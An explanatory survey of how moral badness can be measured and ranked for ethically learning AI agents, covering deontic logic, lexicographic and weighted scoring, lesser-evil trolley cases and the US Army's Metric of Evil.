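# Measures of moral detriment for ranking the actions of ethically learning agents

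## What it means to measure how bad an action is

A measure of moral detriment is a rule that scores or ranks actions by how morally bad they are. Such a rule matters most to an agent that must act when all its options are bad. Classifying actions only as innocent or guilty does not help that agent choose, since all its options fall in the same category.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe a case of this kind, which grew out of talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A left turn takes it off the runway, at the risk of damage to itself and to the runway lights. A right turn risks damage to itself and a collision with a member of the airport staff who has strayed onto the airfield. Straight ahead, a manned aircraft is crossing the runway. The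 control program turns left. Its designers had given it four things to avoid, in order of gravity: hitting a manned aircraft, hitting people, hitting airport hardware, damaging itself. The program picks the route whose gravest risk stands lowest in that order. (Counting the risks would have sent the aircraft straight on, because that route endangers only one thing on the list and each of the turns endangers two.)

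"Moral detriment" is a label for a family of measures, not an established technical term. The measures have names such as evil (in the US Army's Metric of Evil), ethical violation, harm, non-compliance and immorality. Naumov and Yew (2019), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, attach a "cost of sacrifice" to each action and limit how much sacrifice is acceptable. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how much less likely another action would have made a bad outcome, and on the cost of that other action. An action can rank high on one measure and low on another. Steering into the runway lights does harm and breaks a rule, but hardly anyone would blame a pilot for it.

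### Permissible or forbidden, better or worse

Moral verdicts on actions come in two kinds. One is yes-or-no: an act is permissible, meaning not morally forbidden, or it is forbidden. The other is comparative: one act is better or worse than another. The philosopher Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists five structural differences between the two families, and the most obvious is that good and bad have comparatives and superlatives while the traditional yes-or-no categories do not. An outcome can be somewhat bad, or the worst of the lot. No act is "somewhat forbidden". (Whether *wrongness* might have degrees after all is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

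Classifying actions only as permissible or impermissible does not rank the actions within either class. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation and permission, is usually interpreted by dividing possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that, on this interpretation, an act is permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable world. The philosopher James Forrester made the following example famous in 1984: if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Gentle and brutal murder both happen only in unacceptable worlds, so the division does not distinguish them. Logicians who wanted to express such conditional duties therefore ordered the worlds by goodness. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to do what he does in the best of the worlds where he kills her. According to the Internet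 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, such duties are important because most people neglect their duties at times, and what they do next still matters. Standard deontic logic also does not rank permissible acts, so it cannot express "the least you can do", or the idea that an act is allowed although a better one was available.

A ranking also does not determine which actions are permissible. Suppose the aircraft's routes, from least to most bad, are left, right and straight on. Someone who accepts that order can hold that all three are forbidden, that only the left turn is permissible, or that both turns are. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* connects rankings to permissibility with the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. This rules out permitting the right turn while forbidding the left, but it does not set the threshold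 for permissibility. Alastair Norcross, who defends a form of consequentialism without a threshold, thinks that any choice of one will be arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, argues that Norcross cannot justify this claim and that right and wrong can be derived from a graded property. Even if Lawlor is right, the threshold has to be chosen in addition to the ranking.

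Another of Berker's differences bears directly on agents in a corner. Whether an act is permissible usually depends on what else the agent could do, and whether it is better than some other act does not. With working brakes, driving into the runway lights is forbidden. Without them it may be required. It is less bad than hitting a person in either case. (Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, bring Berker's list to an audience of AI researchers, but their summary has this entry the wrong way round.)

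The lesser evil is the least bad of the available options, and it may still be forbidden. Dennis and colleagues build their program on this understanding. The program may carry out a plan that still counts as unethical, but only when no available plan is more ethical.

### Scales and rules for choosing

The aircraft's measure is ordinal, meaning that it only gives an order. Dennis and colleagues record whether a route endangers a concern, but not how badly. They number the concerns from 1 to 4, but 1, 2, 50 and 1,000 would have produced the same choices. On a numerical scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, and an agent needs them when outcomes are uncertain. Knowing that hitting a person is worse than breaking a lamp does not settle whether to accept a one in ten thousand chance of hitting a person to avoid certainly breaking a lamp.

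Sometimes options cannot even be put in a consistent and complete order. Berker points out that a property can have a comparative without coming in degrees. The comparisons might be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Or a large share of the pairs might be incomparable, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. In either case, assigning a number to each option would misrepresent how they compare.

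Most actions are also bad in more than one way, so a measure needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose an agent has three options, each with separate scores for the injury it causes and the deception it involves, where higher scores are worse.

| Option | Injury | Deception | 3 × injury + deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of 3 on injury and 1 on deception, one unit of injury counts as much as three of deception. B is then the least bad, and A and C tie. If the deception weight stays at 1, B remains the least bad for any injury weight between 1 and 5. Above 5 the least bad action is A, and below 1 it is C.

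A lexicographic ordering ranks actions by the highest-priority concern and uses lower ones only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by later ones. If injury comes first, the agent picks A, and would still pick it if A's deception score were 600.

A filter removes options but does not rank those that remain. If it forbids any deception, only C is left. If it also forbids any injury, nothing is left, as in the example of the runway without brakes. Naumov and Yew show how to write a filter as a score by giving every absolutely unacceptable action an infinite cost. This score has the same weakness, because in a true dilemma every action has infinite cost and the score cannot rank them.

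The rules also require different information. If the deception scores were only ordinal, 0, 1 and 2 would describe the three options just as well as 0, 1 and 6. With the new scores, A's weighted sum falls from 6 to 2, and that rule picks A instead of B. The lexicographic ordering still picks A, and the filter still leaves C. A designer who knows only the order of the scores therefore cannot justify a weighted sum.

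That counts in favour of lexicographic orderings, but they have trouble with risk. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes an agent that puts its duties first and uses the value of outcomes to break ties. When every option violates a duty, the agent can still choose by comparing how much duty each option upholds. Taken literally, the rule would let a tiny difference in the chance of killing someone override any amount of good, so the proposed agent rounds the expected values before comparing them. Knoks and Slavkovik object to any fixed order of priority among moral concerns. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but most philosophers think a promise can outweigh a person's welfare in other circumstances.

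*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) approximates a lexicographic ordering with a weighted sum. It is a set of 98 small simulated worlds modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In one world, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. The agent has two norms, which are explicit obligations or prohibitions: do not harm anyone by your own direct act, and keep deaths low. Each norm receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. The lowest norm has weight 1. Each higher norm's weight is calculated by adding 1 to the sum of all the weights below it, then dividing the result by the smallest difference that the designer regards as significant. If that difference is 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1.

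If the ban on direct harm comes first, the weighted averages are 0.995 for doing nothing, 0.997 for the lever and 0.004 for the push, so the lever ranks first. With the norms in the opposite order, they are 0.005, 0.403 and 0.796, and the push ranks first. In the first case, doing nothing and pulling the lever differ by two lives, but their scores differ by only 0.002. The scores order the options as the designers intended, but they are badly misleading if read as amounts of moral badness. The weighted average also stops imitating a strict priority between the norms when differences are small, since a change of less than half a percentage point in compliance with the higher norm can be outweighed by a large enough change in the lower one. This has much the same effect as the rounding in *Absolutist AI*.

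### What a learning agent can do with a measure

The unmanned aircraft learned none of its ethics, because its programmers wrote the ranking. An ethically learning agent gets its moral conduct, or the standard it follows, at least partly from training or examples. Much of the work on such agents uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to obtain as much total reward as possible.

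At each step the agent is in some state, a description of how things stand around it. It takes one of the available actions, which leads, sometimes with an element of chance, to a new state, and it receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

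where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in $s_{t+1}$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *MoralityGym* the agent can move in four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is next to it, which means working a lever or pushing someone. By default it loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm. Nothing in that reward depends on who else dies.

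Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward can represent how good or bad an action is, but not whether it is permissible, because a reward is a matter of degree. They add that an action with a negative reward, though bad at that step, can still belong to the best policy overall if it leads to something better. A single reward number also cannot represent an action as good in one respect and bad in another, as going for a run is healthy but unpleasant.

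A detriment measure can serve as a training signal, a filter on the agent's choices, or a test of its conduct afterwards.

The measure is most commonly used as a training signal, which makes it part of what the agent learns to maximise or minimise. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 and listed 22 papers that alter the reward function to obtain ethical behaviour, 8 that alter the policy and 1 that alters the set of actions. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), for instance, first formalises moral values and then designs the environment in which the agent learns. A training signal needs to be numerical, because training adds rewards up over time and averages them over chance. The numbers also determine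 how much wrongdoing the agent will accept to complete its task. If the goal is worth 100 points and the agent can reach it only by pushing someone, a penalty of 50 for the push will not prevent it.

A filter removes options before the agent chooses, and needs a line between permissible and forbidden ones. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an agent has obligations to wait in front of a bridge and to rescue a drowning person, but cannot do both and has not yet ranked them. It settles on one, a "shield" deletes the moves that conflict with it, and the policy chooses among the rest. If the agent chooses to wait, the shield deletes the step towards the drowning person, and a moral judge who puts rescue first sends feedback that the agent can use to improve its theory of what it has reason to do. Other designers filter whole policies. They give each kind of misconduct a penalty and admit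 only policies whose expected total penalty stays below a limit, as Rosen and colleagues explain in describing their baseline methods. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can pass and still occasionally do something dreadful.

When the measure is used as a test, it doesn't influence the agent's choices, and it often only needs to rank actions. Rosen and colleagues run a policy through 100 episodes by default, record how far it complied with each norm, and report the weighted score separately from the reward it earned. For the aircraft, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) goes further than sampling by proving that the agent always chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (Dennis) describes one version of this check, in which the software went through every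 combination of concerns that the plans might violate.

One measure can serve in two of these roles. *MoralityGym* derives both the cost used in training and the final score from the same ordered list of norms. This is convenient, but if the list omits a norm or has two in the wrong order, the agent will learn the mistake and still score well.

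## Degrees of wrongness and the choice of a lesser evil

Ranking forbidden acts makes sense only if one of them can be worse than another. Most people think that murder is worse than stealing a car, which is worse than breaking a promise to have lunch. Some ancient Stoics disagreed. They held that all moral mistakes are equal, because someone who makes a small mistake fails to act correctly just as surely as someone who makes a large one. The definition of "wrong" as "not permitted" can lead to a similar conclusion, since an act is either permitted or not.

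Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, concedes that wrongness has no degrees but defines a related property that does. Hurka compares this to height. A person either is or is not over six feet tall, but someone who is six feet ten exceeds six feet by much more than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, two acts can both be wrong while one is much more seriously wrong than the other.

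A more serious wrong calls for stronger or longer-lasting guilt, more blame and, if wrongdoers deserve punishment at all, harsher punishment. Hurka uses these responses to test claims about seriousness, but warns that they also depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. Someone who kills out of sadistic hatred deserves more blame than someone who kills in anger at an injustice, even if the two killings are equally serious wrongs. A detriment measure fitted to people's judgments of blame would therefore reflect motives as well as acts.

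### What makes a wrong serious

Hurka works within W. D. Ross's theory that morality consists of several duties, such as keeping promises, not killing and helping others, each with a certain strength. When duties conflict, the stronger side determines what is right. If a wrong act fulfils no duty, its seriousness is the strength of the duty it violates.

Many wrong acts also do some good, and there are at least two ways to measure how wrong such acts are. The absolute-strength view counts only the violated duty, while the gap view subtracts the strength of any duty the act fulfils. Suppose act X violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while act Y violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. X is more serious by absolute strength (10 against 6), but Y is more serious by gap (5 against 4). Both views need actual quantities, not just a ranking of duties.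 Hurka thinks people have rough quantities in mind, since the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise.

For consequentialist duties, which are duties to bring about good results, Hurka favours the gap view. Imagine that you could save ten people from drowning but save only six, because you don't want to miss the start of a television show. By absolute strength, this is as bad as saving nobody. The gap view gives credit for the six. (The gap has to be an amount, not a proportion. Otherwise giving a child one sweet instead of two would be worse than saving six people out of ten.)

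The gap view looks less convincing for deontological duties, such as the duties not to kill or steal, which are not about producing good results. If a doctor kidnaps and kills a homeless person and uses his organs to save five patients, fully subtracting the five lives saved would make the murder considerably less serious than other murders. Hurka doubts that the doctor should feel much less guilt, and expects that a court would give the usual sentence with minor mitigation. But using absolute strength alone also gives odd results, because killing one person to save five would be exactly as serious as killing one to save two.

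For deontological wrongs, Hurka therefore proposes a mixed view that gives some weight to each measure. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives. The duty not to kill is then as strong as the duty to save twenty people. If the measures have equal weight, the seriousness of killing one person, measured in lives that one wrongly fails to save, is as follows.

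| Lives saved by the killing | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

The killing becomes permissible at twenty lives saved, so on the mixed view its wrongness drops from 10.5 at nineteen lives to zero at twenty. Hurka accepts this jump because crossing the line into wrongdoing seems to matter in itself when the duty is deontological. The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed and called killing one person to save one fewer than the threshold only "slightly wrong". Consequentialist duties involve no such jump, because saving nineteen people when you should save twenty is a wrong of size 1.

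The case for the mixed view rests on a few intuitions, and Hurka admits he has no decisive argument against using the gap for everything. The choice between the views also depends on what the measure is for. An agent that must choose between two killings needs the gap, because absolute strength ranks killing to save five people as equal to killing to save two. But the gap alone is a poor guide to guilt. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must either kill his daughter or abandon the Greek expedition to Troy. His two duties are about equally strong, so the gap is close to zero even though the killing is horrible.

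Some moral theories cannot support measurements of how wrong an action is. Kant tests lying promises and suicide by asking whether it would be self-contradictory for everyone to act that way, and a situation cannot be slightly self-contradictory. On a straightforward reading, a lying promise to have lunch is therefore as serious as murder. Rules with built-in exceptions have a milder form of this problem. Under the rule "do not kill unless it saves at least twenty lives", a doctor who kills to save five people breaks the rule to the same extent as a doctor who kills to save two. A designer who gives a machine such rules has to add degrees of wrongness separately.

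Right acts can also differ in importance, though Hurka gives this idea a smaller role. Their importance cannot guide a choice, because the right options in any one situation are equally well supported, but it can affect how much praise an act deserves compared with acts in other situations. Nobody earns praise just for not murdering, but a politician who rightly keeps the country out of a war can take pride in it, more than in a correct minor appointment. Unlike the seriousness of a wrong act, this praise does not depend on the gap between the act and its alternative. Someone who saves ten people from one lake, when the alternative was to save six from another, deserves credit for ten lives, not four. Reversing the sign of a measure of serious wrongness therefore does not produce a measure of praise.

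### What has degrees and what does not

The table below lists the five differences Berker finds between evaluative categories, such as good and bad, and deontic categories, such as required and forbidden.

| | Good and bad | Required, permitted and forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Yes | No |
| Neutral state in between | Yes | No |
| Kind of opposite | Bad is the reverse of good | Forbidden is the absence of permitted |
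| Duality | No | An act is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted |
| Depends on the alternatives | No | Yes |

Knoks and Slavkovik, whose version of this table reverses the last row, also describe right and wrong as duals of each other, but Berker's duals are required and permitted. (Berker sets aside one exception on alternatives. Someone who thinks that intentionally killing an innocent person is always forbidden, even to prevent billions of deaths, doesn't need to look at the other options.)

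The missing neutral state matters when fitting a measure to human judgments. Berker criticises a widely cited 2006 psychology study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, who asked people to rate actions from 1 to 7, where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. The meaning of a 3 on that scale is unclear. If either of two antidotes would save a patient, giving the first is optional, but it is not halfway between forbidden and obligatory.

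Serious wrongness has degrees, as badness does, but it depends on the available alternatives, as permissibility does. Saving six people is a wrong of size 4 if you could have saved ten, but it isn't wrong if six was the most you could save.

Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, argues that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, rather than simply one or the other, and suggests that some abortions may be examples. This is a stronger claim than Hurka's, since murder can be worse than speeding even if both are simply wrong. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by Degrees*, argues that at the fundamental level acts can only be ranked as better or worse, not classed as right or wrong.

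If wrongs differ in seriousness, an agent unsure of the facts can use those differences to choose what to do. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs. One would cure the patient completely and another would kill, but the doctor can't tell these two apart. The third is safe and would cure the patient almost entirely. The safe drug is certain to be the wrong choice given all the facts, because one of the others would have been better. A doctor who only wanted to minimise the chance of acting wrongly would therefore pick one of the other two and risk killing the patient. A doctor who minimises the expected seriousness of the wrong, meaning its seriousness multiplied by its probability, gives the safe drug. But as Hurka notes, Seth Lazar has objected that this rule gives the wrong answers where morality leaves the agent a choice, as in the trolley case.

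### Permitted to turn the trolley, but not required

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many deontologists, who believe in duties that the greater good does not always override, think that the bystander may pull the lever. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) conjecture that most of these deontologists would also say that the bystander may choose not to pull it. They call pulling the lever a lesser-evil option, an act that harms someone who has done nothing to become liable to that harm, and that is permissible, though not required, because every alternative is morally worse.

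A rule that always picks the least bad act cannot produce this verdict, whatever weights it gives to killing and to allowing a death. Let each death the bystander allows count as 1 unit of badness, and each killing as some larger number.

- If a killing counts as 4, pulling the lever scores 4 and doing nothing scores 5. The bystander must pull it.
- If a killing counts as 6, doing nothing is less bad. The bystander must not pull it.
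- If a killing counts as exactly 5, the options tie and both are permissible. But with six people on the main track the bystander must pull the lever, and with four the bystander must not.

Intuitions about the case are not so sensitive to the exact number of lives saved. Lazar and Graham think many people would agree that pulling the lever is optional even when it would save twenty people. Adjusting the weights only moves the point at which the rule switches from forbidding the act to requiring it.

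One possible solution is to consider the bystander's sacrifice. Lazar's earlier paper, *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017), argues that people may decline the morally best act when it would require too great a sacrifice from them, and changes the rule for choosing to allow for this. But pulling a lever requires almost no sacrifice, and the bystander has far less at stake than the people on the tracks. Pulling it might be traumatic, but Lazar and Graham imagine a bystander who never sees the result and immediately forgets the episode, and the choice still seems optional. Paying the bystander enough to make up for the distress would not make killing the one person a duty either.

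Decision theorists have repeatedly suggested to Lazar and Graham another explanation, that killing one and letting five die may be incomparable. This fits the simple case well, because incomparable options can stay incomparable after a small improvement to one of them, so a sixth life need not make either option better than the other. The explanation runs into trouble when the bystander does not know exactly what the levers do.

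### Levers with uncertain effects

Suppose that six people are on the main track, one of them fifty metres ahead of the others. An early switch would save all six and kill the person on the side track. A late switch would kill the person in front, save the other five, and kill the person on the side track as well. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the late switch is permissible. When the early switch is also available, the late switch is wrong, because it kills the same person and saves fewer people. (This is Berker's point about alternatives: the late switch does exactly the same things in both situations.)

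Now the bystander has two levers, one for each switch, and doesn't know which is which. Lazar and Graham think that the bystander may pull either lever or do nothing. But suppose that doing nothing is incomparable with pulling the early switch, and that pulling the late switch is worse than both. Pulling a lever with a 50% chance of working the late switch is then worse than doing nothing, so the bystander has to let six people die. Minimising the expected seriousness of wrongdoing leads to the same result, because doing nothing carries no risk of wrongdoing.

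A defender of incomparability could reply that doing nothing is incomparable with the late switch too, and that the late switch is worse only than the early one. Lazar and Graham answer with a case in which the bad outcome is worse than doing nothing, whatever other options are available. Five people are on the main track. One side track has one person on it and the other has two, and diverting the trolley onto either would save the five. Most deontologists think that killing two people to save five is wrong. In a second version, twenty people are in danger. Diverting the trolley onto the track with one person would save all twenty, while diverting it onto the track with two would save only five.

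To illustrate the difference, suppose a killing counts as 4, allowing a death counts as 1, and the better lever has a 60% chance of leading to the track with one person.

| | Five people in danger | Twenty people in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 |
| Kill one | 4 | 4 |
| Kill two | 8 | 23 |
| Pull the better lever (60% kill one, 40% kill two) | 5.6 | 11.6 |

Scored this way, pulling the lever is slightly worse than doing nothing when five people are in danger, and much better when twenty are. That matches Lazar and Graham's judgment that more lives at stake justify a greater risk of acting wrongly. The incomparability account implies instead that pulling the lever would be a more serious wrong when there are more people to save. It has to keep doing nothing roughly level with killing one in both versions, while killing two falls from 4 units below killing one to 19 units below.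 A 40% risk of killing two then counts for 1.6 units against pulling the lever in the first version and 7.6 in the second.

Lazar and Graham conclude that the lesser evil really is better than doing nothing, and that the rule for getting from "better" to "required" has to change. They call their rule COST+. An act is permissible if no other act is better in expectation. It is also permissible if every better act has at least one of these features:

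- it would cost the agent unreasonably more
- it is better only because it benefits the agent
- it would impose unreasonably more cost on other people.

In the basic trolley case, pulling the lever is permissible because no other act is better, and doing nothing is also permissible because the only better act imposes a death on somebody. If there is an early lever and a late one, and the bystander can tell them apart, pulling the late one is forbidden because pulling the early one is better and imposes no extra harm. If the bystander cannot tell them apart, pulling either lever is permissible, and so is doing nothing.

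Lazar and Graham tentatively suggest that requiring a harm is harder to justify than permitting it because people are not there to serve as resources for others. Permitting someone to kill the person on the side track already compromises that person's status, and requiring it would compromise that status further, because sparing him would then be wrong. They add that someone who was free not to cause a harm may owe the victim more compensation than someone who was required to cause it.

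The rule has gaps, some of which Lazar and Graham point out. It does not define "unreasonable", so it cannot give the number of lives at which pulling the lever becomes a duty. When different acts would harm different people, it treats the victim as an anonymous placeholder, which makes both philosophers uneasy. They also doubt that anyone can keep adding a clause for every exception. Lazar has since planned a single principle that weighs the agent's duty to do one thing rather than another against the permission not to. An agent following a rule of this kind may also make choices that no single scale can represent, and its preferences may even be circular. Lazar and Graham do not mind, because the rule allows such choices without requiring them.

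Helen Frowe is the main critic of lesser-evil options in the trolley case. *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) argues that people are ordinarily required to harm someone when doing so is the lesser evil. Frowe treats these cases as rescues, and her argument depends on the principle that people must prevent harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. If she is right, the simple rule gives the correct verdict on the trolley after all.

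Lazar and Graham reply with a trolley that is heading for Bill. A bystander can turn it towards Bob, who has freely consented to this although he would prefer to live. Turning it violates no right and requires no sacrifice from the bystander, yet it seems optional. The example is weakened by the fact that one person dies in either case, so Frowe could restrict the principle to acts that reduce the total harm. A case with two people in Bill's place would be a fairer test. *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by Hallvard Lillehammer, also rejects Frowe's principle, and adds an independent argument from the philosopher Frances Kamm that the bystander may leave the lever alone.

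### What a measure has to represent

A detriment measure that respects these distinctions needs more than one number for each act. To capture serious wrongness on Hurka's mixed view, it has to record the strength of the violated duty separately from the good that the act does. Killing one person to save five and wrongly failing to save fifteen both come to 15 once the good is subtracted, but the killing is the more serious wrong, at 17.5. A program that stores only the net figure loses this difference. The measure also has to specify where permissibility begins, because a permissible act has no degree of wrongness.

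To judge lesser-evil options, the program needs separate figures for the overall balance of moral reasons, the burden on the agent and the burden imposed on others, along with limits on the burdens that can be morally required. It uses these to identify the permissible acts, some of which may be worse than others. It has to do this from the full list of options each time, because adding the early switch changes whether the late one is permissible.

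Training an agent to minimise a single badness score removes the option not to pull the lever. If pulling it scores better, the agent will pull it every time. Designers could instead filter out impermissible acts and decide separately how the agent should choose among the rest. Whether a machine needs this freedom depends on the reason for it. Lazar and Graham base the option on the status of the person on the side track, which is the same whether a human being or a machine pulls the lever. If the reason were instead to spare the person at the lever from trauma, a machine that cannot suffer could do without the option.

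## The US Army's Metric of Evil and its successor

The Metric of Evil is a computer model that compares two military actions and identifies the lesser evil. Gregory Tackett proposed the idea in a 2009 draft report for a US Army research centre, and the Army had the University of Alabama in Huntsville develop it. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes the model and its weaknesses. Reed helped build the model, and Jones is a philosopher at the same university.

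The metric's designers begin with a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, in which 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines reported facing ethical situations where they did not know how to respond. The metric is meant to help commanders compare plans in advance. To see what would happen if a plan destroyed fewer cultural sites, a commander could change that number and run the model again. The designers did not intend the metric for split-second decisions or for controlling robots, though they saw it as a step towards both.

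Tackett defined evil as intentional harm. The Huntsville team widened this to harm that the actor intends or could anticipate, and included damage to infrastructure and violations of laws and treaties. Harm to animals and the environment does not count.

### How the metric adds up evil

For each action, the user estimates 27 consequences, such as the number of non-combatants killed. The metric then calculates the evil of the action as

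$$E=\sum_{i} n_i^{D}\, m_i^{F}\, w_i .$$

- $n_i$ is the amount of consequence $i$, for example the number of deaths.
- $D$, the Diminishment Factor, controls how much each further instance of a harm adds.
- $m_i$ is a number for intention, which depends on whether the actor intended the consequence, only anticipated it, or did neither.
- $F$, the Evil Power Factor, controls how much intention matters.
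- $w_i$ is the weight of that kind of consequence. The 27 weights add up to 100%.

The user enters a low estimate, a high estimate and a confidence level for each consequence, and says whether the consequence is intended. Two other settings represent the user's risk aversion, or how much certainty about the final result matters. The designers fix the weights, $D$, $F$ and the values of $m$. The metric calculates the evil for the low and high estimates, combines the two figures according to the risk settings and compares the actions. If their scores are close enough, it treats them as equally evil, because the scores are more precise than the judgments behind them.

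The designers fitted the model twice, which gave values for $D$ of 0.85 and 0.5. Suppose one plan kills 25 civilians, another kills 100, and nothing else differs. With $D=0.5$, the metric takes square roots and compares 5 with 10, so four times the deaths counts only twice as much. With $D=0.85$, it counts about 3.2 times as much. Reed and Jones write that when $D$ is below 1, each further harm adds progressively more evil, but their formula does the opposite. At 0.5, the first death adds 1 unit, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth adds 0.05. (They still draw the right conclusion, that whether a harm occurs matters much more than how much of it occurs.)

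Reed and Jones also explain $F$ backwards. They write that a small $F$ makes intended harm worse than foreseen harm, and that a large $F$ makes the two similar. They do not give the values of $m$, but suppose it is 1 for intended harm and 0.5 for foreseen harm. If $F$ were 0, both kinds would count equally. With $F=3$, its value in both fits, intended harm would count eight times as much. With $D=0.5$, 64 foreseen deaths would then be as evil as one intended death.

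A $D$ below 1 also makes the total depend on where one action ends and the next begins. With $D = 0.5$, one raid that kills 100 civilians scores 10, while four raids that kill 25 each score 20 in total. A commander can avoid the problem by scoring each plan as a whole. That would be harder in reinforcement learning, which adds up penalties step by step. An agent penalized by this score for each action would learn to prefer one large raid to several small ones with the same death toll.

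### Fitting the weights to expert judgment

To calibrate the metric, the team consulted 35 experts. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or civilian Army staff, and the other fifteen were religious professionals or professors of subjects such as philosophy and history. Each expert received two of four historical cases. The experts judged, for instance, whether the United States' actions in Afghanistan were more or less evil than the Taliban's. They also compared actions from different cases, such as those of the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs and those of the United States in Afghanistan.

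The metric counted as agreeing with an expert if it ranked the same action as more evil, by any margin. The team adjusted the weights, $F$, and $D$ until agreement stopped improving. One fit kept all 27 weights above zero, while a second let weights fall to zero, which matched the experts better and left only three consequences in the metric.

| Consequences | All weights above zero | Zero weights allowed |
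|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Non-combatants left without essentials, homeless, unemployed or economically damaged (4 items) | 12% | 0% |
| Friendly and enemy troops killed, wounded, or captured or missing (6 items) | 9% | 3% |
| Essential, cultural and other facilities destroyed, whether friendly, enemy or neutral (9 items) | 27% | 0% |
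| Major and minor violations of laws and treaties, and broken national promises (5 items) | 12% | 0% |

Reed and Jones take the 90% weight to mean that civilian deaths account for 90% of an action's evil, but their share also depends on the amount of each kind of harm. In the better fit, the 3% weight for troops applies only to enemy soldiers captured or missing. With $D=0.5$, capturing 900 of them contributes 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, as much as killing one civilian with the same degree of intention. Killing those 900 soldiers instead contributes nothing, and neither does wounding any number of civilians. The experts are unlikely to have ranked these harms this way.

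The better fit is weak evidence that the other 24 consequences don't matter. A search that may set weights to zero has more freedom, so it should match the experts at least as well even if those consequences do matter. With only four cases, a consequence can also get a weight of zero just because it did not help to separate the actions in those cases. Reed and Jones accept that four cases and 35 experts cannot support strong generalisations. They suggest trying cases with few civilian deaths but a lot of other harm.

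The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil* page reports a comparison of four versions of the model with 50 people and 12 sets of random answers. The best version agreed with the experts about as well as the human groups did. However, the team calibrated the model on the same four cases it used for the comparison. The result shows that a formula can reproduce the experts' judgments of those cases, but does not show whether it would predict their judgment of a new one.

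### From casualties to violated principles

One participant asked how many casualties the defence of capitalism, democracy or communism could justify, a question the Metric of Evil cannot represent. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) therefore built a successor, the Relative Ethical Violation model, in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*. It scores violations of principles instead of counting casualties.

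The principles came from four sources: W. D. Ross's list of duties, a standard set of principles of medical ethics, the US Law of Armed Conflict, and just war theory as the Catholic Catechism presents it. A principle earned 2 points for each of the two military sources it appeared in and 1 point for each of the others. Four principles scored at least 4 of the 6 possible points.

- **Civilian non-maleficence:** avoid harming civilians, especially intentionally.
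- **Necessity:** act only if the action is militarily necessary and peaceful attempts have failed.
- **Proportionality:** do not cause damage disproportionately in excess of what the aggression caused.
- **Prospect of success:** do not inflict harm for a lost cause.

Keeping promises scored 1 and avoiding harm to combatants scored 2, so the model leaves both out.

To compare actions A and B, the model calculates

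$$\Delta V_{AB}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\,(v_{Bj}-v_{Aj})\,w_j ,$$

where $v_{Aj}$ is the extent to which A violates principle $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that principle. According to the paper, the model suggests A if the result is negative and B if it is positive. This is backwards. The formula subtracts A's violations from B's, so a positive result means that B is worse.

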